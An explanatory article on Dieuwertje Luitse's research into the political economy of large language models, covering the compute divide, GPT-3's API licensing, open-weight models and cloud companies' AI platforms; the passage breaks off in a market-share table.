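# Dieuwertje Luitse on the political economy of large language models

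## Who Dieuwertje Luitse is and what the research asks

Dieuwertje Luitse is a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam. She studies who controls the means of making artificial intelligence (AI) and what that control lets them do. Her best-known work is "The great Transformer", a 2021 article about large language models (LLMs). LLMs are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of it, and people use them for many language tasks. Luitse and her co-author, Wiebke Denkena, argued that LLMs shift power towards big technology companies. Luitse has since studied the Amazon, Microsoft and Google businesses that rent out computing for AI and, with Tobias Blanke and Thomas Poell, the competitions in which teams build AI for medical imaging.

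### Career and public work

Luitse works in the Department of Media Studies and at the Amsterdam School for Cultural Analysis. In June 2026 the University of Amsterdam still listed her as a PhD candidate. Her doctoral project concerns the ethics and politics of data and AI in healthcare. It is part of a university programme on AI for health decisions that brings together computer scientists, medical researchers, lawyers and humanities scholars. Her research on language models and cloud computing falls under a further interest listed on her profile, computational infrastructures and the history of AI systems. In the university's list of her publications, Denkena appears only as co-author of the 2021 article.

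That further interest has brought her the most notice. In June 2025 the Amsterdam School for Cultural Analysis gave its Article Award to her study of the three cloud companies, as Luitse (2025) announced on Bluesky. A year earlier she co-wrote a conference contribution, *The Political Economy of AI as Platform* (2024), with Fernando van der Vlist, Anne Helmond and three other researchers, on an industry changed by the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

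She also works on evaluation, the tests developers use to decide whether a model is good enough. Luitse and Anna Schjøtt Hansen organised a conference called "The Politics of Machine Learning Evaluation" and, with Blanke, edit a collection of articles on the subject in the journal *Digital Society*. One contributor examined how workers label emotions in the data behind software that is supposed to read people's feelings. Luitse also co-organises the Critical AI Seminar Series at the university's Faculty of Humanities. The series' 2025–26 programme had four talks, with Louise Amoore and Alexander Campolo as the opening speakers.

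Bias comes up mainly in her medical work. In May 2025 she spoke in Nijmegen about using transparent documentation to reduce dataset bias in medical AI. A 2024 conference paper examined how the rules for building and labelling medical datasets produce "otherness", roughly the marking of some bodies as departures from a norm. So her public views cover the power of technology companies, other people's dependence on them, bias in data, and the politics of evaluation. None of the publications and talks on her university profile is about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them) or catastrophic risk.

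### What a political economy of AI is about

The political economy of AI is the study of who owns and controls the resources needed to make AI, and what power and profit follow from that. It differs from the more familiar study of whether models are accurate or biased.

Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Someone interested in accuracy will count the cases it misses, and someone interested in bias will check whether it misses them more often in women, say, or in patients from one ethnic group. A political economist will want to know whose data and chips the software runs on, what the hospital pays for them, whether it could switch suppliers, and who can inspect the software. The hospital could be unable to switch even if the software passed every test of accuracy and fairness.

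Luitse (2024) separates the two concerns similarly in *Platform power in AI*. She acknowledges the research on bias and discrimination, then turns to what she calls relations of dependency, in which outside developers build AI with tools and in environments that the cloud companies still control. Customers who have invested in one company's tools face lock-in, because switching takes time, money and computing resources.

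Dependency is not harmful in itself. The same hospital depends on an electricity company, and few people worry about that. Dependency on AI is more worrying because there are few suppliers, switching is costly, and the supplier can set terms alone, but a researcher has to demonstrate each of these conditions rather than assume it. The two kinds of question also overlap. Luitse argues that concentrated resources keep academics, regulators and the public from helping to build AI systems and from auditing them, and that ownership therefore partly determines who can look for bias.

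Drawing on earlier work in business and media studies, Luitse identifies three resources: data, expertise and compute. Compute means processing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres. Large technology companies collect enormous amounts of data through their services and can pay to hire experts away from others. They also own the chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games and which turned out to suit training neural networks.

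Luitse's evidence for the scale of this comes partly from Ahmed and Wahed (2020). *The De-democratization of AI* gave the literature the term "compute divide" for the gap between the few organisations that can afford large-scale compute and everyone else. Nur Ahmed was then at a Canadian business school and Muntasir Wahed at Virginia Tech. On expertise, they cite a count of 180 faculty members whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. On compute, they compare the estimated $35 million cost of training AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, with the $90 million annual budget of the world's largest robotics lab, at Carnegie Mellon University.

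### The compute divide

Ahmed and Wahed start from a change in hardware. They write that until about 2011, AI researchers mostly used the same general-purpose processors as everyone else, and the compute used for AI doubled roughly every two years. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, and the work moved to specialised chips. Researchers who had competed mainly on the quality of their algorithms now competed on equipment as well.

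Their model treats an organisation's research output as a function of five inputs: knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. More of any one input, with the others held fixed, means more output. An organisation can also use inputs it doesn't own. For example, a university without enough chips can use a company's by writing papers with its staff. The model therefore predicts that organisations with poor access to equipment will fall behind once equipment matters more, unless they find a partner.

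To test this, they gathered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some in AI and some in other areas such as software engineering and mobile computing. They needed an event that made compute more important and that research organisations had not planned for, so they chose the 2012 edition of ImageNet, an image recognition contest. The winners had trained a deep neural network on GPUs, and their success surprised most of the field.

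The authors then used a statistical technique called the generalised synthetic control method. From the conferences that deep learning had barely touched, they estimated how many papers each group of organisations would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. The difference between that estimate and the real number is the effect they report:

| Group | Papers per year at each AI conference, compared with the estimate |
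|---|---|
| Large technology firms (Fortune Global 500) | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The university ranks come from the QS World University Rankings. The figure for firms is very large, given that these firms averaged only 23 papers a year per computer science conference. They reached that figure by publishing more papers alone and by working with universities, primarily elite ones. That fits the model, because the firms had chips and private datasets and the elite universities had trained scientists. Ahmed and Wahed also found that historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions in the United States were underrepresented at the top AI conferences.

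The method works only if deep learning did not affect the comparison conferences. If a firm moved researchers from software engineering to AI, it would publish less at software engineering conferences and more at AI conferences, and the estimate would exaggerate its gain. Still, a shift this large, with firms and elite universities rising while lower-ranked universities fell, is hard to attribute to that alone.

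The inference from deep learning to compute is weaker. Chips, private data and trained researchers all became more valuable after 2012, and counting papers cannot separate their effects. For compute, Ahmed and Wahed rely on a text analysis that gives weight to words common in one group's papers and rare in the others'. It indicated that large technology firms published more on deep learning than either elite or non-elite universities did. They conclude that compute explains the divergence "in part", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

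Later work supports the pattern for the models that matter most to Luitse. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that purely academic teams had become scarcer in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They therefore expect universities to play a smaller part in scrutinising such models, which is close to Luitse's worry about auditing.

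*Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers about what their projects needed and what held them back. They expressed more concern about talent and data than about compute, and academic and industry researchers differed little on this. The result is evidence against the view that compute is the only barrier that matters, but it is less of a problem for Luitse's account, since talent and data are the other two resources on her list. The survey may also miss the effect of researchers' earlier choices. For example, a university group that gave up on training large models years ago has no reason to name compute as an obstacle to its present project.

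Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher and one of Besiroglu's co-authors, questions whether the compute divide will last. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, he compares the most advanced models with a "meek" model on a budget of $1,000 a year. At first, big spending buys a big lead. But each further increase in compute improves performance by less, while chips and algorithms get better for everybody, so within a few years the cheap model improves as fast as the expensive one, then faster, and the gap shrinks. If Thompson is right, AI capabilities will spread much more widely than the compute divide suggests. His argument is about performance, though, and a company could lose its lead in performance and still own the data centres in which everyone's models run.

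### Two ideas of infrastructural power

Ownership figures show who has the resources, but not how an owner turns them into power over other people. Luitse's approach to this question differs from that of much of her field, which mostly studies whole markets. The economist Cecilia Rikap, for example, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft in her book *The Rulers* as the rulers of modern capitalism, to whom almost all other firms must pay "intellectual rents" to compete, according to Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026). Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, call the dominant cloud firms a "choke point" in the economy as a whole, but they also find that these firms have moved from dominating their partners towards collaborating with them. Luitse does not dispute analyses on this scale, but she thinks researchers should look more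 closely at the products themselves: the chips, software tools and access rules through which a company exercises power over individual developers.

She calls what happens there infrastructural power, which is, broadly, the power someone exercises by setting the technical conditions under which others must work. She uses two versions of the concept.

In the cloud study, Luitse adapts the work of Laleh Khalili, a scholar of international politics, to define infrastructural power as a platform's ability to bind together computing infrastructure, the habits and methods of AI developers, ways of talking about AI, and procedures for governing its use. In this definition, the platform's strategic aim is to reproduce and enforce capitalist relations. In other words, the company arranges these things so that others keep needing what it owns and paying for it. This power is spread across the whole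 network of services rather than contained in any single contract or chip.

The study of medical-imaging competitions follows the French philosopher Michel Foucault instead. Foucault saw exercising power as structuring what other people can do, which does not require giving orders. A competition organiser exercises this kind of power by choosing the task, the data and the scoring rule, which set the limits within which entrants are free to try anything they like.

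The two versions require different evidence. For the Foucauldian one, a researcher only has to show that someone's rules or tools widened or narrowed other people's options, whatever the motive. Khalili's version includes a motive, so the researcher must also show what the company was trying to achieve, which is harder to do from outside. Luitse seems aware of this, because in the cloud study she repeatedly writes that the platforms "attempt" to exercise power, which is a more careful claim than that they succeed.

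In October 2025, shortly before the Dutch elections, voters who typed political questions into Google sometimes received an AI Overview, an answer that Google's AI composes and displays with the search results. Deep Culture, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, studied these answers with the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur. Deep Culture (2025) reported that larger parties often benefited and that Google changed its use of the feature three times during the run-up to the vote. The Dutch public broadcaster NOS, which published the findings, reported that GroenLinks-PvdA, D66 and the VVD came up most often in answers to general political questions, and smaller parties much less often. Luitse reposted the announcement on Bluesky, but Deep Culture presents the study as its own research.

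Google decided what searchers would see and changed that decision in the middle of an election campaign, and the parties had no say over the feature. This is infrastructural power in Foucault's sense, even though Google told nobody how to vote and appearing more often in an answer does not in itself win a party votes. To call it infrastructural power in the sense Luitse takes from Khalili, one would also have to connect switching the feature on and off to how Google makes money, and the Dutch findings offer very little on that point.

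## The 2021 argument about Transformers and GPT-3

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI Ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on large language models that she had written with Emily Bender and two others, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021). Gebru said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned. Luitse and Denkena side with Gebru's account and mention the dismissal in the abstract of *The great Transformer* (2021) because it set off a public controversy about corporate influence over AI research.

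The episode shows what a company can do to its own researcher. Luitse and Denkena address the wider question of what the owner of a large language model can do to people it does not employ. The account of their argument below draws on the article's abstract, Luitse's later papers and work by scholars who cite the article.

In 2017 Google introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most LLMs, and started a race to build ever bigger models. Bigger models need more compute, and few organisations own enough. Once an organisation has trained such a model, others build on it, so it becomes part of the infrastructure of AI research and development. Its owner can sell access, and buyers come to depend on the owner.

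*The Political Economy of AI as Platform*, by Fernando van der Vlist and Anne Helmond, cites the article for the point that models like GPT favour larger companies because the models need so much cloud computing. *Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) cites it on AI's spread into other industries through products and services. *AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging* (Luitse, Blanke and Poell, 2025) cites it on large technology companies' heavy investment in computing.

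Luitse and Denkena state outright that the development of LLMs is tied to how the largest technology firms make their money, and that the models give those firms still more power. They are more tentative about monopolisation and dependency, saying only that the sale of GPT-3 raises questions about them. The abstract contains no dated forecast that later events could refute, but those events can still show whether power shifted and how the questions about monopolisation and dependency are turning out.

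### Why the Transformer rewarded size

Before 2017, the leading neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary at each word. It cannot start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, so a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time.

Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, got rid of the running summary in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their network represents each word as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by three matrices it has learned. The results are a query (roughly, what information would help to interpret this word), a key (what information this word can supply) and a value (the information itself). The network then calculates

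softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words in the text, and d is the length of each key. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K compares every query with every key and gives a score for each pair of words. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the keys are long. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives each word a weighted average of the values. In "The nurse shut the window because she was cold", a trained network can put a large weight on "nurse" when it processes "she".

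This operation, called self-attention, does not have to process words one after another. It consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do in parallel. The advantage is greatest in training, when the whole text is already available. When generating text, a model still produces its output one token at a time.

Nothing in the formula requires a big model, so the race for size was partly a choice that researchers made. Vaswani and colleagues presented their design partly as a way to save computation. Their larger translation model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs, using a small fraction of the computation that the best earlier systems needed. Developers then used the saving to build bigger models, because larger Transformers trained on more text kept getting better. Research culture also encouraged size. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm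 in AI* (2024) describes a field in which a few benchmarks define progress and reviewers ask for large-scale experiments that exceed most university labs' budgets.

Google also published the design for anyone to use, and OpenAI built GPT-3 with it. This counts against any account in which the inventor of a technology controls everyone who adopts it. It is less of a problem for Luitse and Denkena's argument, because a free design helps only those who can afford to train a model with it.

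### What it took to train GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported training it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore

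6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

A single chip sustaining 28 trillion operations a second would take a little over 350 years to train GPT-3. A thousand of them would take about 130 days if they lost no time passing data to one another. Brown and colleagues trained the model on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

At an illustrative price of $1.50 per chip per hour, the final training run would cost about $4.7 million. Most university departments could not pay that, but a government or a large foundation could, so this cost alone cannot explain why so few organisations build models like this. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists other costs, including data-centre capacity, networking, electricity, engineers and repeated experiments. It also describes how the advantage accumulates as a firm with more compute builds better models, which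 attract customers, whose money pays for more infrastructure.

Other firms caught up with GPT-3 quickly. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) reports that by the end of 2021 the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu had announced models of 245 billion and 260 billion parameters. OpenAI had no monopoly on very large models, but the new owners were also big technology companies. They also gave outsiders access through an application programming interface (API), which let people use the models without seeing inside them.

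### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, but it kept the model's successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and offered access through an API. At first it gave a small number of people free trials, and it said it planned to charge later. On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, explained the arrangement that year in The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3*. Microsoft would be the only company outside OpenAI with direct access to the code and the model. Everyone else could only send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI could withdraw access from developers who built on GPT-3, whereas those who had built products on GPT-2 owned a copy and could keep using it.

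OpenAI had to do part of this because GPT-3 was so large. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 350 gigabytes. A leading GPU of the time had 32 gigabytes of memory, so a user would have needed at least eleven just to load it. Riedl considered it too big to move easily to another cloud. But its size doesn't explain the exclusivity, since OpenAI could have released the model to the few organisations able to run it, or licensed it to several companies. OpenAI made a business decision to do neither, which is the sort of thing Luitse and Denkena have in mind when they write of corporate efforts to "commodify" LLMs.

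Luitse later wrote that outsiders cannot view, evaluate or modify the models that companies sell through APIs. The claim about evaluation is too strong, because a customer can send a model thousands of questions and count the wrong answers. But the customer cannot inspect the parameters, repeat the training, or make sure that the model will be the same next month. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* makes the point more carefully, saying that outside researchers may find it harder to replicate and improve a model if they don't have the raw model.

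Riedl also worried that academics, charities and activists might not be able to afford the API, and that OpenAI, which could see customers' prompts and the model's answers, might copy their best product ideas. He raised these concerns as questions, much as Luitse and Denkena did a year later. Nobody could have answered them in 2020, because OpenAI had barely started selling access to the API.

### Models as platforms

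The 2021 abstract calls LLMs "infrastructural components" but doesn't explain why one model should be useful to so many different customers. Burkhardt and Rieder (2024), in *Foundation models are platform models*, attribute this usefulness to prompting. Users direct the model by writing instructions in ordinary language, so even people who can't write code can program it. This makes the model a platform in the computing sense, something others can build on.

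Bernhard Rieder explains the economics in *The Political Economy of AI as Platform*. Cloud companies have long rented out chips and software that suit almost any machine-learning task, but the customer then has to collect examples and train a model, which can be very expensive. They have also sold ready-made models for common jobs such as classifying documents or detecting fraud, but then the company has to do the training again for each new job. With a foundation model, the company pays for one huge training run and customers adapt the result to their own tasks. Rieder calls this a "universal service platform".

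Burkhardt and Rieder conclude that foundation models and prompting further strengthen big tech's dominance, partly because of centralisation and lock-in. Their argument is close to that of the 2021 article but depends less on size, since they argue that even a fairly small model could give its owner a strong position if enough people built on it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, but its *Competition in Generative AI* takes a similar view, warning that a handful of corporations could end up owning the digital infrastructure of the whole economy.

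Prompting also makes lock-in weaker in one respect. A company that has written its instructions in plain English can try them on another provider's model in an afternoon, whereas moving its data and software to another cloud may take months. The company may have to adjust the prompts, and it will have to retest a product with many parts, but this is much less work than retraining a model. Rieder writes that success "is not guaranteed" for the universal platforms, since providers may still have to do a lot of work for each field, such as licensing data and checking facts.

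### Microsoft and OpenAI after the licence

OpenAI was both a supplier to its API customers and a dependent customer of Microsoft. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), published by the British think tank Common Wealth, calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite" and traces this position to 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment of $1 billion. Over the years, Microsoft invested partly in the form of credit for processing power on Azure, its own cloud.

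The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of big tech, described the terms as they stood in early 2025. OpenAI no longer had to get all its compute from Microsoft. But Azure was still the only cloud that offered OpenAI's API, and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and took 20 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would deny Microsoft access to its most advanced technology. AI Now's researchers see a shift from exclusivity to mutual dependence.

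The two companies changed the terms again in October 2025. Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI's restructured business and had given up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which left OpenAI free to buy compute elsewhere. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

"Satellite" was a fair description in 2020 but no longer is. AI Now's researchers also thought OpenAI was unlikely to make much money from ChatGPT's users, but its revenue has since grown fast, largely through ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI still runs at a loss, so it needs outside funding.

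Its competitors have similar arrangements. Anthropic has deals with Google and Amazon, and the French developer Mistral has one with Microsoft. Common Wealth found that Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and noted that the investor gets some of this money back when the start-up rents the investor's cloud services. According to *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, the largest cloud companies may simultaneously sell a developer its compute, invest in it, bring its models to market and compete with it.

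The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence against the idea that the established companies would monopolise the models themselves. It is weaker evidence against the claim that LLMs shift power towards those companies, because they can profit from a rival's success by renting it computing power and owning shares in it. How much power this gives them depends on whether the rival can get computing power and investment elsewhere, and OpenAI has more alternatives now than when it trained GPT-3.

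### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a more serious difficulty for the 2021 argument. In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size (Lee, Li and Widder 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*). A month later the programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, free software that runs such models on ordinary computers. It can store each parameter in as little as four bits, with some loss of quality. At that precision the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA needs about 6.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Less than three years earlier, a model of that standard had needed eleven data-centre chips. Someone who runs LLaMA at home pays no API fees, and the developer cannot switch it off.

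By late 2026, there were strong open-weight models from several countries. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. The best closed models are still ahead, but a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms now has alternatives, which GPT-3's customers lacked in 2020.

Whether open weights also reduce the concentration of power is a separate question. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. They take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, so most people who want to use the model will have to rent computers to run it, though they can choose which company to rent from. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that open models encourage competition among the companies that host them. They also cite earlier work by David Gray Widder, one of the three authors, which argues that even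 the most open model does not let people participate meaningfully while a few firms own the compute needed to train and run it. Common Wealth goes further and says big tech has co-opted open source, because outside developers improved Llama for free and built their products around it after Meta released it.

The AI Now Institute made a related argument after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek launched a model in January 2025 that was comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. It argued that cloud companies will profit from controlling the supply of compute if it stays scarce, and from increased use if models become more efficient. This has some merit, but it is hard to test because the same firms win whatever happens. The argument would be wrong if competition between clouds drove the price of compute down to what it costs to provide, or if enough people stopped renting compute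 and ran models on their own machines.

Lee and colleagues investigated the second possibility using 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026. Volunteers with no company affiliation made about 65 per cent of the changes in the earliest months and about 30 per cent by 2026. Companies and the project's core team made up the difference. Code for Nvidia's chips received roughly 800 changes, nearly twice as many as code for Apple's, although Gerganov had started the project so that people wouldn't need expensive GPUs. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for downloading open models.

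The authors conclude that control has moved to chip makers and to Hugging Face. Their figures measure who does the work, which is not quite the same as who is in charge. Companies that pay engineers to make llama.cpp run on their chips also help its users. The code remains open, so anyone who objects to what Hugging Face does with it can copy it and develop their own version. They would have to find people to maintain it, though, and companies employ a growing share of the current maintainers.

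## How Amazon, Microsoft and Google built their AI clouds

Anyone who wants to run an open model too large for their own machine will probably rent computers, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell AI products. In "Platform power in AI" (*Internet Policy Review*, June 2024), Luitse examines how Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud developed these products, and how the products give the three companies power over the people who build AI with them.

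Her study starts in 2017, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a shift from a "mobile first to an AI first world". It ends in April 2021, before foundation models came to dominate the industry, so it describes the position these companies had built before ChatGPT arrived.

### Reading old product pages

Luitse calls her method "evolutionary platform technography". The media scholar Taina Bucher uses "technography" to mean describing how a technical system works, and whom it works for, by closely reading material about it. Luitse extends this to how a system changes over time. She retrieved each company's AI product pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages. Cloud companies constantly rename, merge and delete products, so it is hard to tell from their current websites how the range grew. She also searched four company blogs for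 posts on AI and machine learning, and added press releases, media coverage and industry reports. She used the product pages to chart which services each company offered and when, then read the other documents closely to work out the strategy behind them.

Luitse sorts the cloud products into three layers. Suppose a parcel company wants software that reads handwritten addresses. At the bottom layer, infrastructure as a service, it rents chips and storage, and its programmers do everything else. At the middle layer, platform as a service, its programmers prepare data and train models using the tools in a development environment such as Amazon's SageMaker, while Amazon manages the machines. At the top layer, AI as a service, the company sends photographs of parcels to a ready-made model through an API and gets text back. Each higher layer saves the customer work and leaves more of the decisions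 to the cloud company.

### Vertical integration

A company integrates vertically when it owns successive stages of production, like an oil company that owns wells, refineries and petrol stations. Luitse finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all done this with AI. Google and Amazon integrated the furthest, down to the chips.

Google's AI researchers needed hardware that could keep up with their neural networks, so Google developed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and announced it in 2016. Outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them through Google Cloud. Google also gave away TensorFlow, open-source software for building models, and optimised it for TPUs. Amazon followed with a chip for running trained models, Inferentia, in 2019 and a chip for training them, Trainium, in 2020. Customers could use these only through Amazon's software. Microsoft still relied on chips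 from Intel and Nvidia.

TensorFlow runs on Nvidia's chips as well as Google's TPU, so a developer who learned it could still leave Google. But anyone who wanted to use the TPU had to go to Google for it.

The middle layer offers better evidence. By April 2021 Amazon's SageMaker had 23 components, including tools for labelling and cleaning data and for training, deploying and monitoring models and checking them for bias. Google's platform covered a similar range. A customer who uses Amazon's tools at every stage has to replace them all to leave, and Luitse thinks this is how integration produces lock-in. But SageMaker also let customers bring their own algorithms and test models on their own machines, and it worked with Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many computers. Luitse gives little weight to these features, which make leaving easier.

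### Complementary innovation

The business scholar Annabelle Gawer uses the term "complementary innovation" for outsiders building on a platform's core and making it more valuable. Luitse uses the idea to explain how the cloud companies moved into other industries. Amazon and Google released language services trained on health data, such as Amazon Comprehend Medical. Amazon also sold Monitron, which monitors factory machinery, and advertised it as the same technology it used in its own warehouses. Microsoft aimed its Azure Percept platform at retailers.

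The companies also connected AI services to businesses they already owned. Amazon, for example, used Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks. Customers could have Mechanical Turk workers label data through SageMaker Ground Truth and review a model's predictions through Amazon Augmented AI, or they could use their own employees instead. Amazon marketed Augmented AI as a way to help build responsible systems, although researchers have criticised Mechanical Turk for exploiting its workers. Luitse concludes that the cloud companies get to decide what "responsible" means, and Amazon's definition evidently did not include the working conditions of the people checking the model.

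Most of these examples are products that Amazon, Google and Microsoft built themselves, so they don't show outsiders innovating in Gawer's sense. Van der Vlist and colleagues have better evidence of outside innovation. In June 2023 they counted about 79,000 listings in the three companies' online marketplaces, where other firms sell software and services for the cloud. About 8 per cent mentioned AI or machine learning.

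Launching a product for an industry is also much easier than gaining power over it. Microsoft withdrew Azure Percept in 2023, and Amazon stopped selling Monitron to new customers in 2024. Readers of the 2021 product pages could not have known this, so a launch is best treated as evidence only of a company's ambition.

### Abstraction

In computing, abstraction means hiding a complicated operation behind a simple command, and all programmers rely on it. Luitse argues that it also gives power to whoever decides what to hide. Her most extreme case is automated machine learning, or AutoML, which Microsoft and Google both offered. The customer supplies examples, and the service designs, trains and tests a neural network. The customer gets a working model but has little say in how the service made it.

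Azure's no-code designer hides less, so it is easier to see where a customer loses choices. A chain of garden centres with no programmers might use it to predict next week's plant sales. An employee would drag a box containing past sales onto the screen, then connect it to other boxes that fill gaps in the records, set some weeks aside for testing, train a model and measure its errors.

She can use only the models and tools that Microsoft offers. If the forecasts are always too low in hot weather, she can swap one box for another, but she cannot check how a box works or reprogram it. A colleague who knew Python could have added their own script, but nobody at the chain does. The chain wants a forecast every Monday, so it has to put the finished model into service. The designer required customers to do this on Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's version of Kubernetes, so the chain could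 not use a cheaper cloud or a computer at head office. To leave Azure, it would have to rebuild the model elsewhere.

These losses differ in kind. Hiding the code takes no freedom from the employee, who couldn't have written it and can use the designer only because the code is hidden. But a drag-and-drop tool doesn't need to require that the finished model run on Azure. Even if Microsoft had engineering reasons for supporting only one deployment service, the requirement meant that the chain would pay Microsoft for as long as it used the model. This is the clearest evidence of lock-in in the study.

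### How far the evidence goes

Luitse acknowledges that her sources are "strategic and self-serving" and that they cannot reveal the controls written into contracts or whether a company has broken competition law. Van der Vlist and colleagues, who use similar material, point out that technical documentation has to be accurate because developers will run into trouble if it isn't. That is a reasonable defence of claims about what a product does. Microsoft's documentation is good evidence that the designer required Azure Kubernetes Service, but it doesn't show how many customers used the designer, whether they wanted to leave, or what leaving would have cost. Luitse relies on earlier work by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West for the claim that switching takes a lot of time and money.

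Her wording mostly reflects this. For example, she writes in her summary of the study for *The Political Economy of AI as Platform* that integration "could lead to" lock-in. But she is less careful about the designer's customers, whom she describes as "being locked into" Azure.

A deeper problem is that almost any product would fit the argument. Open-source software counts as a source of power because it attracts developers to the cloud, and a closed API counts because developers can't take the model elsewhere. Both claims may be true, but a stricter test would specify beforehand what would count as evidence of weak power. That evidence might include tools that export finished models in a standard format, low charges for moving data out, and customers who leave.

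There is also a good case that these products give people more freedom. If a small firm can't afford to buy a chip, it can rent one for an afternoon. Tan and Thelen say companies move to the cloud mainly for cost and flexibility, since they pay only for what they use and don't have to build data centres for their busiest day. They also cite a Gartner survey in which as many as 81 per cent of firms used more than one cloud provider. Kubernetes has become a standard across clouds, and the data company Databricks sells its service on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's.

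The 81 per cent figure is evidence that companies can avoid putting everything in one cloud, but it is weak evidence that they can switch providers. A bank that keeps customer records on Azure and runs fraud detection on AWS has two suppliers, but may still find it very expensive to move either system.

Outages show dependence on a cloud provider more directly. Tan and Thelen recount that when part of AWS went down in late 2025, the disruption reached Lloyds Bank, the messaging app Signal and the British government's website. Many organisations therefore rely on Amazon from hour to hour, even if they could arrange alternatives given a year's notice.

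### The business behind the products

In *Big AI*, van der Vlist and colleagues examined the same three companies at a single point in time, January 2023. They used software to collect every product page from the companies' directories, which gave them 852 products and services. Only 86 were in the AI and machine learning category, but many more mentioned AI in their documentation: about 49 per cent of Google's products, 37 per cent of Microsoft's and 9 per cent of Amazon's. The researchers then mapped the references between product pages. At Google and Microsoft, the AI platforms were at the centre of the map.

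This supports Luitse's account of integration across a much larger set of products. It has a similar weakness, because a reference from one page to another may mean that a customer needs both products or just that Google wants to sell both. *Big AI* adds more on start-ups. All three companies give young AI firms free cloud credits, training and technical advice. A start-up that builds its product on free computing will later have to pay for it or move to another provider, and by then moving is harder. Van der Vlist and colleagues see this as a source of lock-in, though they don't measure how many start-ups stay.

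Tan and Thelen offer an explanation for why the companies went beyond renting out hardware, which neither study of product pages can establish. Between 2014 and 2016 the cloud companies fought a price war, often answering each other's cuts within days. Smaller competitors dropped out, but profit margins on plain rented servers stayed thin. The survivors therefore moved into specialised services, for which they could charge large corporate customers more. The search for higher margins is the kind of motive that Khalili's version of infrastructural power requires. But firms in ordinary competitive markets also look for higher margins when a basic product stops making money, so the motive alone doesn't show that customers ended up worse off.

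Tan and Thelen disagree with Luitse about how integrated these companies are, and call the arrangement "semivertical". AI hardware improves so quickly that a company making everything itself could soon be stuck with an inferior part, so the cloud companies own some of each layer and find partners for the rest. Microsoft now designs AI chips but still buys Nvidia's. Neither company dominates the other, though if anything Microsoft needs Nvidia more. The cloud companies do dominate weaker partners, such as the makers of server racks.

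Tan and Thelen also report that in 2023 more than 60,000 AWS employees, roughly half its staff, worked on customer relations. AWS would have less reason to employ so many people in this role if its customers could never leave, although some of these employees work on winning new business.

### The market in late 2026

Luitse gave the three companies 68 per cent of the world cloud market, citing the analysts Synergy Research Group. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, published Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026:

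| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 29% | 26% |
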